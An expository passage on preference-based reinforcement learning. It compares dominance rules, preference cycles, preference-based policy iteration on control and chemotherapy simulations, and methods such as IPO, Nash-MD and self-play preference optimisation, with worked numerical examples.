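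Fürnkranz and colleagues suggested comparing policies by stochastic dominance. One policy dominates another if, for every outcome T, it is at least as likely to produce T or something better. Suppose a person ranks three outcomes A ≻ B ≻ C. The first policy produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first policy dominates because it is more likely to produce A (0.5 against 0.4) and more likely to produce A or B (0.8 against 0.7).

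Every utility function that ranks the outcomes correctly agrees with this verdict. To see why, write the expected utility of a policy as

J = u(C) + P(A or B) × (u(B) − u(C)) + P(A) × (u(A) − u(B))

Both differences in utility are positive, whatever their size, so raising either probability raises J. If one policy has the higher P(A) and the other has the higher P(A or B), the sizes of the differences determine which policy has the higher J. The preference relation doesn't contain that information, and stochastic dominance doesn't rank the two policies.

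Probabilistic dominance can rank more pairs of policies. It compares trajectories drawn at random, one from each policy, and the better policy is the one whose trajectory wins more often. This means a win rate above 50%, counting ties as half a win.

**Table 10: the rules applied to outcomes ranked A ≻ B ≻ C**

| First policy | Second policy | Dominance | Stochastic dominance | Probabilistic dominance | Expected utility |
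|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, equally often | Always C | First | First | First | First |
| A 50%, B 30%, C 20% | A 40%, B 30%, C 30% | No answer | First | First | First |
| A 60%, C 40% | Always B | No answer | No answer | First | Depends on the differences |

The last row shows the danger of probabilistic dominance. Suppose A is survival with a small tumour, B is survival with a slightly larger one, and C is death. The first treatment leads to A for 60% of patients and C for the other 40%, while the second always leads to B. The rule picks the first treatment, which kills 40% of patients, over one that kills nobody, because it depends only on how often a policy wins and not on how badly it loses. The first treatment has the higher expected utility only if u(B) is less than 60% of the way from u(C) to u(A), and a doctor with a lexicographic priority on survival would never choose it.

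### Distributions over incomparable outcomes

Stochastic dominance relies on levels of quality, and incomparable outcomes don't form levels. Fürnkranz's group therefore adopted a more general definition, published by Massey in 1987, that uses increasing sets. A set of outcomes is increasing if, for every outcome in it, it also contains everything at least as good. One policy dominates another if, for each increasing set (or each one in a chosen family), it is at least as likely to produce an outcome in that set. For A ≻ B ≻ C, the increasing sets are {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}, which gives the same test as before.

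With incomparable outcomes, this test can be very hard to pass. In the earlier chemotherapy example, treatment result X was better than Z on both toxicity and tumour size, and Y was incomparable to both. The sets {Y} and {X, Z} are both increasing, and every result is in exactly one of them, so if one policy is more likely than another to land in one set, it is less likely to land in the other. Neither policy can dominate unless both give Y the same probability. Suppose one policy produces X 98% of the time and Y 2%, while another produces Z 99% of the time and Y 1%. The first looks much better, since nearly all its patients get X instead of Z, but the rule doesn't rank one above the other.

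Using fewer sets produces more answers, some of them doubtful. The simplest family has one set for each outcome, containing that outcome and every other that is at least as good. Suppose toxicity and tumour size can each be 1 or 2. One policy gives half its patients the best outcome, (1, 1), and the other half the worst, (2, 2). Another gives half its patients (1, 2) and the other half (2, 1).

| Increasing set | Best or worst | Mixed results |
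|---|---|---|
| **The best result** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **(1, 2) or better** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **(2, 1) or better** | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **The worst result or better** | 1 | 1 |
| **Anything except the worst** | 0.5 | 1 |

The simplest family contains only the first four sets, so by that test the policy with a 50% chance of the worst result dominates. Adding the fifth set removes the dominance. A utility function equal to the negative sum of toxicity and tumour size would rate the policies equally, while someone who thinks a patient can bear one problem but not both would clearly prefer the mixed results. The simplest family therefore ranks one policy above the other when the person's comparisons don't support that ranking.

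Stochastic dominance never produces a cycle, because it compares probabilities, and the ordering of numbers is transitive. But several policies can remain undominated, and the learner then needs some other reason to choose among them.

### A cycle from consistent preferences

Probabilistic dominance can produce cycles even when the human ranks all the outcomes consistently. Number nine outcomes from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and take three policies that each produce three of them with equal probability:

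- Policy P produces 2, 4 or 9.
- Policy Q produces 1, 6 or 8.
- Policy R produces 3, 5 or 7.

Comparing an outcome from P with one from Q gives nine equally likely pairs. P's 2 and 4 each beat only the 1, and its 9 beats everything, so P wins five of the nine. Q also wins five of nine against R, because its 6 beats 3 and 5, and its 8 beats all three. R wins five of nine against P, because its 3 beats the 2, and its 5 and 7 each beat both the 2 and the 4. So P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, each with probability 5/9. Sets of dice with this property are called non-transitive dice.

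Here, the judgements of outcomes are consistent, and the cycle appears only when the rule combines them into a judgement of policies. In Tversky's experiment, by contrast, people made cyclic choices between gambles, and Table 2 contains a cycle between single responses.

If each outcome's utility equals its number, all three policies have an expected utility of 5, and a learner that maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. Raising the utility of outcome 9 to 12 puts P ahead. Making the utilities of outcomes 1 and 2 very low instead puts R ahead, because R never produces those outcomes. Ranking by expected utility never leads to a cycle, but the order of the policies depends on the utilities chosen.

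A learner that switches whenever it finds a policy that beats its current one more than 50% of the time could go from R to Q, from Q to P, and from P back to R, with each switch appearing to be an improvement. Detecting a win rate of 5/9 would also take a lot of data, since the observed rate would typically lie two standard errors from 50% only after about 320 independent comparisons. A learner can avoid the cycle by picking one of the three policies at random each time. This mixture wins 50% of the time against each of them, and equilibrium policies build on this idea.

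### Preference-based policy iteration

There are usually far too many policies to compare them all. In their 2012 algorithm, preference-based policy iteration, Fürnkranz and colleagues compare actions within a state instead. The learner needs a simulator that can start from any state it chooses. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that acts at random.
2. Choose a sample of states. In each one, simulate every action several times, following the current policy after the first action. Each simulated run is called a roll-out.
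3. For each pair of actions, compare the roll-outs that began with one action to those that began with the other. If one action does significantly better, record a preference for it.
4. Train a classifier for each pair of actions to predict, from the state, which action is better.
5. In a new state, count each classifier's prediction as a vote, and take the action with the most votes.
6. Repeat from step 2 with this new policy. Stop when the policy no longer improves or after ten rounds.

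Counting wins in step 3 applies probabilistic dominance to two policies that differ only in their first action. If the task provides rewards, step 3 can also compare their averages.

The voting in step 5 ranks the actions even when the predictions form a cycle. Suppose A, B and C in Table 2 are actions in the same state, and the classifiers have learned the probabilities in the table. If each classifier splits its vote in proportion to its predicted probabilities, the totals are the same as in the Bradley-Terry fit, with A and B tied and C last. If each classifier instead gives its whole vote to the likely winner, every action gets one vote. So the classifiers can store the cycle correctly, but the policy acts on a single score for each action, and those scores don't show the cycle.

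Using a separate classifier for every pair of actions also limits the number of actions. Three actions need three classifiers, 17 need 136, and 1,000 need almost half a million. The main problem is memory, because training time grows with the number of recorded preferences and not with the number of classifiers. A language model has too many possible responses for this design, so a pairwise model of responses has to be one network that takes both responses as input.

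A deeper limitation is that preferences don't carry over from one state to another. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the Bellman equation, which defines a state's value in terms of the reward there and the values of the states that can follow. Learning that a state is valuable therefore raises the estimated values of the states that lead to it. Fürnkranz and his co-authors had no such equation for preferences, so their learner has to run new simulations in every state it samples. They also left open when preferences between single actions are enough to find the best policy. A later algorithm by Wirth and Fürnkranz learns more from each preference by estimating how likely each choice in a trajectory is to have caused it, then updating several states at once.

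### Balancing a pole and climbing a hill

In their first test, the researchers measured how much it helps to record every clear comparison instead of only the best action. They used two standard control problems. In one, the learner pushes a cart to balance a pole on it, and a policy succeeded if the pole stayed up for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 simulated seconds. In the other, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and a policy succeeded if the car got out in fewer than 75 steps.

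Both problems normally have three actions: a push in one direction, a push in the other, and no push. The researchers also divided the range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 actions, and added some random noise to every push. They then compared three ways of learning from the same kind of roll-outs:

- **Best action only:** the learner records an action if it is significantly better than all the others in that state, and otherwise learns nothing from the state. This is the original method, which Lagoudakis and Parr published in 2003.
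- **Best action in pairs:** the learner uses the same information, but records it as a preference for the best action over each of the others.
- **All pairs:** the learner records every significant difference between two actions, whether or not either of them is the best.

Suppose two of five actions are equally good and the other three are clearly worse. No single action is best, so the first two methods record nothing. The third records six preferences for a good action over a bad one, and up to three more among the bad ones.

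The experiments covered 75 combinations of settings with ten runs each, or 750 runs per task. As the number of actions grew, the highest success rate of the two best-action methods fell, while that of the all-pairs method stayed about the same. The all-pairs method also usually needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. When many actions are similar, one rarely beats all the rest, so the best-action methods had to discard more states as the number of actions grew. The second of the best-action methods also learns from pairs and had the same difficulty, so the all-pairs method's advantage came from the extra comparisons, not from pairwise classifiers.

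However, the test did not check the argument by Fürnkranz's group that a learner does not need a precise value for every action, because no method in the test learned such values. The results show that a ranking is better than a record of the best action, but they are no evidence that a ranking is better than a utility function. The preferences also came from average numerical rewards in the simulator, since the original method could not have learned from anything else.

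In a further experiment, the learner compared two randomly chosen actions per state, which allowed it to visit more states. For the same number of simulated steps, it did worse than when it compared all the actions. Ten sets of roll-outs give up to 20 comparisons when the learner tries five actions in each of two states, but only five when it tries two actions in each of five states. For the same number of recorded preferences, neither approach was clearly better. If people made the comparisons, their time would probably cost more than the simulations, so a learner could ask about one pair per state with little loss in performance.

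### Chemotherapy without an exchange rate

The second test used comparisons that didn't come from a numerical reward. It simulated six months of chemotherapy, with a monthly dose of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0 times the maximum. The chance of dying in a given month depended on the sum of tumour size and toxicity. It was about 2% when both were 0 and about 13% when both were 1.

Zhao and colleagues, who designed the simulation in 2009, trained a policy on a numerical reward. The reward required four thresholds and eight scores, including the −60 for death, and they noted that these numbers strongly influenced the results. Preference-based policy iteration replaces the numbers with the three rules described earlier, which put survival first and do not specify how much smaller a tumour must be to make up for extra toxicity.

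To compare two doses in a given state, the program simulated ten pairs of treatments and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often. It trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested the final policy on 200 new ones. The other policies in the test gave everyone the same dose (one policy for each of the four doses) or chose a dose at random each month.

None of these six policies was better than another on both average toxicity and average tumour size. That is a weak standard, because even choosing doses at random met it. A stricter test is whether a mixture of the fixed doses could do better on both measures, such as giving half the patients a low dose throughout and the other half a high one. Some mixtures could beat the random policy this way, but none could beat the learned policy. The learned policy also had a significantly lower death rate than the others.

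The test shows that the learner can find a sensible treatment policy without being given an exchange rate between toxicity and tumour size. It does not show that the learner does better than Zhao's method, because none of the six policies was trained on a numerical reward. The simulation also has a built-in exchange rate, since the risk of death depends on the sum of toxicity and tumour size, which makes a unit of each equally dangerous. The learner never saw this formula, but when one simulated patient died and the other survived, the comparison tended to favour the dose that had kept the sum lower.

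A program made all the comparisons by applying the rules, so the test can't show whether doctors would judge whole treatments this way or how consistent they would be. Doctors also couldn't supply as much data. Four doses make six pairs, so comparing each pair ten times takes 60 judgements per state. Sampling 1,000 states would take 60,000 judgements in a single round of the algorithm.

### Ranking whole policies

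Another approach compares whole policies, but only a few at a time. Wirth and colleagues describe a method of this kind by Busa-Fekete and colleagues, based on evolution strategies. Evolution strategies generate a group of candidate policies by randomly changing a policy's parameters, keep the best candidates, and generate the next group from them. This selection depends only on which candidates are best, so a ranking can replace numerical scores.

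The method gets this ranking by running the candidates and comparing their trajectories in pairs. An incomparable pair counts as half a win for each candidate. For every two candidates, the learner estimates a win rate and a confidence interval, and the result is settled once the interval excludes 50%. The learner stops comparing two candidates once their result is settled, or once it has determined for both whether they are among the best. A clearly good or clearly bad candidate may still have to run, because the learner may need comparisons with it to rank the others.

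Because win rates can form cycles, the method ranks candidates by how many others they beat. If P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P, all three tie with one win each. The top places always go to the smallest group of candidates in which every member beats every candidate outside the group. If m of the K candidates belong to this group, each member has at least K − m wins. An outsider loses to all m members and can't beat itself, so it has at most K − m − 1. A drawback is that the order of two policies can depend on which others are present. With only P and Q as candidates, P ranks first, but adding R makes them equal.

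Busa-Fekete's group used the same chemotherapy simulation and did include learners trained on numerical rewards, among them SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each method could train on up to 10,000 simulated treatments, and the group repeated the experiment 100 times. SARSA learned fastest and earned about as much reward as the others, while preference-based policy iteration earned the least of the learning methods. With fewer than 4,000 training treatments, however, the two preference-based methods kept more patients alive than the methods trained on rewards.

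The researchers then lowered the risk of death, so that a patient with toxicity and tumour size of 1 had a monthly risk of about 0.7% instead of 13%. The many deaths had made the training data less informative because two deaths are incomparable. If half the patients die under each treatment, a quarter of the comparisons are between two deaths. With the lower risk, the preference-based methods now earned no more reward than a fixed or random dose, but they had the highest survival rate.

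The researchers took this as a sign that the reward does not express the real aim of the treatment. That seems right, but the problem may be the particular reward they chose. The comparison rules give survival absolute priority, while a reward of −60 for death lets the learner trade survival for other benefits. A reward of −600 might have matched the survival rate achieved with the comparison rules, so the result is stronger evidence against the value −60 than against numerical rewards in general.

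Ranking policies this way takes many comparisons. The chemotherapy experiment used seven candidates at a time, which makes 21 pairs, and for each pair the method compares every run of one candidate with every run of the other. With three runs per candidate, that is 189 comparisons. With 100 runs, the maximum the researchers allowed, it is 210,000, although the early stopping would avoid some of them. A program can make that many comparisons quickly, but people can't. Wirth and colleagues also point out that the method can't reuse its comparisons, because every new pair of policies needs new ones.

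### Inferring the policy a person has in mind

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, get by with far fewer comparisons by making a strong assumption about how people judge. They assume that the person has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what that policy would do. The learner shows two short trajectories from the same starting state, and the probability that the person prefers the first is

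P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = Φ((d(τ₂) − d(τ₁)) / σ)

Here, d(τ) is the average distance between trajectory τ and the trajectories that the target policy would produce from the same state. The learner calculates each distance by adding up the differences in states and actions at each step. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ describes how noisy the person's answers are. If σ is 1 and the two trajectories have distances of 2 and 3, the person prefers the closer one 84% of the time.

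The target policy is unknown, so the learner keeps a posterior distribution over all policies of a certain form, starting from a prior that gives higher probability to small parameter values. It draws a large sample of policies from the posterior and uses the most probable one.

Choosing questions carefully can greatly reduce the number needed. One strategy draws two policies from the current distribution and asks about a state where they behave very differently. Another compares many possible questions and picks the one whose answer should change the distribution most. In the mountain car problem, this second strategy did as well with 50 questions as random selection did with more than 500. Random questions were uninformative there because many policies for the car behave almost identically. Careful selection made little difference in a task where a two-part robot swings itself up into a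 handstand, because 25 random questions were already enough. It also made little difference in learning to balance a bicycle.

These numbers are low, but a program gave all the answers by comparing distances to a hand-designed target policy, just as the learner assumed. Real people may not judge by similarity. If the target policy gets the car out of the valley in 70 steps, a trajectory that gets out in 60 by a different route may be further from the target than one that takes 72. The model would then predict that the person prefers the slower one. Adding up differences in position and speed is reasonable for a car, but Wirth and colleagues warn that such distances are hard to use when states have many dimensions.

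The method never learns how good an outcome is, so it has no utility function in the usual sense. It still relies on numbers, because the distances determine how strongly each answer counts for or against a policy. The human's answers are purely ordinal, and the numerical information comes from how the designers define the distance.

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) reduce the number of comparisons by learning a numerical estimate of a policy's return. They had robot swarms in mind, for which an expert can hardly write a reward function or demonstrate the right behaviour but can often still say which of two demonstrations is better. In each round, the learner demonstrates one new policy, and the expert compares it with the best one so far. From these judgements, the learner estimates returns even for policies the expert has never seen, and uses the estimates to decide what to demonstrate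 next. Each new policy therefore requires one comparison, whereas ranking seven candidates directly requires at least 21, one for each pair, unless the learner assumes that the results are transitive.

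## Policies that win comparisons against every alternative

A pairwise preference model can represent the cycle in Table 2, but preference-based policy iteration converted the model's predictions into votes, which again obscured the cycle. Another approach keeps the predicted probabilities and optimises the policy's win rate. A win rate depends on two policies, so the learner also needs a second policy to compare against.

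### A fixed opponent

The simplest opponent is one that never changes. Azar and colleagues proposed this in 2023 as identity preference optimisation (IPO). *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives its objective as

maximise P(π ≻ μ) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where μ is the opponent. This is the penalised objective for utilities with one change: a response's win rate against μ takes the place of its utility. The solution therefore has the same form as before:

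π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ μ) / β) / Z

**Table 11: IPO's policy for the preferences in Table 2 (uniform reference policy, β = 0.1, rounded)**

| Opponent | Win rates of A, B and C | Probabilities of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.26, 0.04, 0.71 |
| Always B | 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.01 |
| Always C | 0.4, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.02, 0.94, 0.05 |
| Each a third of the time | 0.53, 0.53, 0.43 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 |

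Any of the three responses can become the usual answer, depending on the opponent. With the consistent preferences in Table 1, A has the highest win rate against every opponent, although the probability of choosing A still varies. In practice, the opponent is the policy that produced the responses people compared. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) writes IPO's solution as an explicit function of the preferences, this sampling policy and the reference policy. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's responses can therefore end up with a different policy, even if people's preferences are the same.

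IPO needs neither reinforcement learning nor a trained preference model. Like DPO, it adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. Write h for how far training has raised the winner relative to the loser:

h = log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser))

loss(π) = Σ (h − 1/(2β))²

DPO's loss keeps falling as h grows, while IPO's is lowest at h = 1/(2β). If all ten judgements favour A over B and β is 0.1, IPO stops increasing h at 5, where A's probability relative to B's has risen by a factor of 148, but DPO keeps increasing h. If the judgements split 7–3, IPO's target for h is 5 for seven of them and −5 for the other three, so h settles at the average, 2.

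The two methods differ because they average different quantities. Azar and colleagues started from a general objective, set out in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), which maximises the average of Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, this is the usual objective of maximising utility. But the log odds are 4.6 for a 99% preference, 6.9 for 99.9% and infinite for 100%, so near-unanimous judgements can outweigh the penalty. IPO uses the probabilities unchanged, hence the "identity" in its name. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) mentions a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO avoided it.

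The limit on h can leave the rejected response more likely than the preferred one. If the reference policy gives the rejected response 1,000 times as often, making the preferred response 148 times more likely relative to the rejected one still leaves the rejected response about seven times as likely. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that this can happen even when IPO's loss is zero. Like DPO, IPO does not determine how often the policy gives responses that nobody has judged.

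IPO avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption but, like DPO, still fits a utility function implicitly. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) identifies a response's utility in IPO as its win rate against the reference policy.

IPO also ranks responses in the same order as a Bradley-Terry fit if both responses in every pair come from the same policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the fitted utilities then predict each response's win rate against that policy exactly. A higher utility always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings match. This is why A and B tied in the Bradley-Terry fit to Table 2 and tie again in the last row of Table 11. Standard RLHF has a fixed opponent too, although none appears in its objective.

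### A game between two policies

To remove the dependence on one opponent, the learner can look for the policy whose worst win rate against any opponent is as high as possible:

maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

Comparing policies can be treated as a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win more of the comparisons. No policy can guarantee winning more than half, because it wins exactly half against a copy of itself. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy guarantees at least half. If both players use that policy, neither can gain by switching, so their choices form a Nash equilibrium. The policy is called a von Neumann winner in research on learning from comparisons and a maximal lottery in voting theory.

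If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium always gives that response. In Table 1 this is A. Table 2 has no such response, so the equilibrium has to mix. Each response must then win exactly half its comparisons against the mixture, since an opponent could exploit anything better. Call the probabilities a, b and c. A beats B by 20 points above an even split and loses to C by 10, so A breaks even if 0.2b = 0.1c. B loses to A by 20 points and beats C by 30, so B breaks even if 0.2a = 0.3c. The probabilities that satisfy both conditions and add up to 1 are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. The win rates against this mixture are:

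- **Always A:** 1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.5
- **Always B:** 1/2 × 0.3 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.5
- **Always C:** 1/2 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.2 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.5

An opponent that mixes the three responses also wins half the time, since its win rate is an average of their win rates. B has the highest win rate in the table, 80% over C, but the smallest share of the mixture. Giving B more often would raise the win rate of an opponent that always gives A.

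**Table 12: the strongest opponent of each policy under Table 2**

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Strongest opponent | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Always C | 60% |
| 0, 1, 0 | Always A | 70% |
| 0, 0, 1 | Always B | 80% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Always A or always B | 53% |
| 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 (from the Bradley-Terry fit, β = 1) | Always A | 55% |
| 0.5, 0.17, 0.33 | None | 50% |

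*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium as one half minus its worst win rate, including the penalties for deviating from the reference policy. Without these penalties, the distance is 0.05 for the policy from the Bradley-Terry fit and 0 for the equilibrium.

Maximising the win rate and maximising utility can give different policies even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Munos and colleagues construct an example with three responses whose utilities are 0, 2.20 and 0.69. If the policy is unconstrained, always giving the second response is best on both measures. But suppose the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing only those two then has an expected utility of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third. Yet the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time.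 It wins two thirds of its comparisons with the first response and loses most of those with the second, but the second makes up only a third of the mixture. Like probabilistic dominance, the equilibrium ignores how much utility is lost when a policy loses a comparison.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* traces this kind of learning to a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues. Munos and colleagues then developed a version for language models called Nash learning from human feedback. This method replaces RLHF's reward model with a pairwise preference model and searches for an equilibrium instead of maximising reward.

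The preference model is itself a language model. It receives a text, two summaries, and an instruction to output 1 or 2 for the better summary. The researchers convert one of its output values into a probability, then train the network to give high probabilities to the choices people made. The theory assumes that P(A ≻ B) and P(B ≻ A) add up to 1, but they may not, because the network reads the two summaries in order.

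Each player also pays a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

P(π ≻ π′) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β × KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The game with penalties has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(P(y ≻ π\*) / β) / Z. This is IPO's solution when the policy is its own opponent. For Table 2 with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium probabilities are 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24 when β is 0.1. When β is 0.01, they are 0.51, 0.17 and 0.32, close to the equilibrium without penalties.

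A learner can't find this policy by always switching to the best response against its current one, because it would keep going round the cycle. The classical remedy is to play against the average of all past policies, but with language models this means storing many large networks. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD (the letters stand for mirror descent), stores only the current policy and the reference policy. Each update has two steps, where η is the step size:

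1. Form an opponent m between the current policy and the reference policy: m(y) ∝ π(y)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
2. Start from m and raise the responses that do well against it: π_new(y) ∝ m(y) × exp(η × P(y ≻ m)).

With the step sizes in their proof, the opponent in the first update is the reference policy. For Table 2 with β = 0.1, that update gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16, the same policy that IPO gives in the last row of Table 11. The second update gives 0.48, 0.36 and 0.15. B's probability falls because the opponent now produces A more often.

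They prove that after T updates the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the current policy is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)). This guarantee applies to the latest policy, whereas earlier guarantees for many such games applied only to an average of past policies. But it requires many updates when β is small. At β = 0.008, the value in their experiments, the bound after 10,000 updates is still 12.5, which is too large to show that the policy is close to the equilibrium. The proof also assumes exact win rates and a policy with a separate probability for every response.

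The version for neural networks approximates these updates by sampling. For each prompt, the program generates one response y from the current policy and one response y′ from the opponent. It then makes y more likely in proportion to

P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

and less likely if this is negative. The opponent combines the current and reference policies one word fragment at a time, which is not quite the mixture in the theory. People could also judge each new pair directly, which would make the preference model unnecessary but require their answers during training.

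### The summarisation experiment

The researchers tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained all the policies for 10,000 steps from the same starting model, which also served as the reference policy. One policy was trained by RLHF on a reward model. The others differed mainly in how much of the reference policy was mixed into the opponent they trained against. A much larger model, PaLM 2 Large, judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of policies, so sampling error is at most about 2.3 percentage points.

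**Table 13: win rates in the summarisation experiment**

| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Against the RLHF policy | Against the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the policy plays itself) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 (a fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

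The last row is the strongest evidence against training with a fixed opponent. The policy in that row trained only to beat the reference policy, yet it did so less often than any other trained policy in the study. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited errors the preference model makes in comparisons with this opponent.

The advantage over RLHF is less convincing. As the share increases, the win rate drops from 59.8% to 51.9% and then rises to 56.1%. These changes are larger than the sampling error, so differences between training runs probably matter too. Each setting was run only once, so the best result is likely to be partly luck. PaLM 2's judgments also differed from those of the model used in training. The policy that played itself scored 0.741 against the RLHF policy by the training objective, but won only 48.9% of PaLM 2's comparisons. The first figure includes the penalty,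 which may explain part of the gap, but a pairwise model has errors that a policy can exploit, just as a utility function does. Munos and colleagues say they did not set out to show that either approach is better.

### Self-play

The simplest way to train for the game is to have one policy play both roles, which is possible because both players have the same options and the same aim. Swamy and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimisation (2024), samples several trajectories from the current policy, compares them with one another, and uses each trajectory's share of wins as its reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the policy on these rewards. The learner does not have to fit a utility function, and the rewards change as the policy changes.

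IPO becomes a self-play method if the program keeps generating new pairs from the current policy. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* calls this online version equivalent to Nash-MD. Munos and colleagues identify it more precisely as the special case of Nash-MD in which the opponent includes none of the reference policy. The policy may then circle the equilibrium without converging, although some later variants do converge.

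### Representing a cycle with two numbers per response

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model can represent cycles without running a network on every pair of responses. It gives each response a vector, which is a short list of numbers, and calculates every preference from two vectors. In the smallest version, A has the numbers (a₁, a₂), B has (b₁, b₂), and

P(A ≻ B) = σ(a₁b₂ − a₂b₁)

Swapping A and B reverses the sign, so the two probabilities add up to 1. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula becomes σ(a₁ − b₁), which is the Bradley-Terry model. Letting the second number vary makes cycles possible. The vectors (1, 0) for A, (−1, 0.847) for B and (−1.158, −0.405) for C reproduce all the probabilities in Table 2. More complicated sets of preferences need longer vectors.

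Representing more kinds of preferences is useful only if it improves predictions. Munos and colleagues trained a pairwise model and a utility function, each with 3 billion parameters, on the same 92,820 human comparisons of summaries. On held-out comparisons, the pairwise model's accuracy peaked at about 78% and the utility function's at about 76%. This gain is small and may not come from representing cycles, since a network that sees both summaries can also compare them directly, for instance by detecting that only one mentions a key fact. The test set also contained only comparisons that people made with high confidence, which probably excludes many of the close calls where cycles tend to occur.

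### Random answers and unstable cycles

An equilibrium policy may give different answers to the same question. Pásztor and colleagues object to this where consistency and reliability matter. A hospital, for example, would not want to choose between treatments by lottery. However, the equilibrium has to be random only when no response beats all the others, and a policy that maximises utility with a penalty is also random.

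Randomness also makes the policy less sensitive to small changes in opinion. In Table 2, suppose the share of people who prefer A to B rises from 70% to 72%. A Bradley-Terry fit then ranks A first, so a policy that maximises utility without a penalty always gives A. If the share falls to 68%, it always gives B. The equilibrium changes little between the two cases. Its probabilities for A, B and C are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.35 in the first and 0.52, 0.17 and 0.31 in the second. Munos and colleagues make the same argument with a similar example.

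The argument fails when the cycle is weak. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 51% of the time, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. If C's win rate over A drops to 49%, A beats both others and the equilibrium always gives A. A few misjudged comparisons could cause this jump. But the jump barely affects the win rate, because if A beats both others 51% of the time, it beats the old mixture only 50.7% of the time. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) gives a general bound, extending earlier work by Dudík and colleagues. If every estimated probability is within 2 percentage points of the truth, the equilibrium calculated from the estimates loses at most 4 points of its guaranteed win rate.

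So treating noise as a cycle does limited harm but brings no benefit. It is unclear from the evidence how many of the cycles in people's preferences are real, and the summarisation experiment provides little evidence of cycles between whole policies. The policy with a share of 0.125 beat all 13 others. The cycles further down the ranking depend on differences too small to distinguish from noise. For instance, the RLHF policy beat the self-play policy, which beat a policy averaged over training, which beat the RLHF policy, each about 51% of the time. Averaging over many posts could still hide cycles between the summaries of a single post.

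### Cost, and whether the gains last

Bhatia and colleagues show that, without assumptions about how preferences are related, the number of comparisons needed to find the equilibrium grows with the square of the number of options, because the learner has to estimate every pair. A neural network avoids this by generalising between similar responses, but training still takes more compute than RLHF. Nash-MD, for example, has to run two networks to generate each of the opponent's responses. Pásztor and colleagues add that an opponent that keeps changing can slow convergence.

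Later work reports gains, but it's hard to attribute them to the game. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied self-play to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, two text-to-image models. The current policy plays against its previous version, with penalties for moving away from that version and from the reference policy. The paper reports that the method consistently outperforms existing preference-based methods.

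However, their theory requires each image's average win rate against the previous policy, which is impractical to estimate, so they instead use a logistic loss on pairs of images, as in DPO. The method can still favour images that beat the previous policy, because a Bradley-Terry model fitted to pairs from that policy ranks images by their win rate against it. But training also uses newly generated images, whereas DPO for image models normally uses a fixed data set. Comparisons of new images improve DPO as well, so they could explain part of the gain.

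Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give a theoretical reason to expect modest gains. They consider a game whose payoffs are log odds of winning instead of win rates. If the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the game's equilibrium is the RLHF policy. If the model is slightly wrong, the equilibrium differs from that policy roughly in proportion to the error. A developer whose data show only weak cycles would therefore lose little by fitting a utility function.

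### Letting one policy answer second

Koriyama and Liang also object that preparing for the worst opponent is too pessimistic, because a model answering a user faces no adversary. Two alternatives replace the simultaneous game with a sequence of responses.

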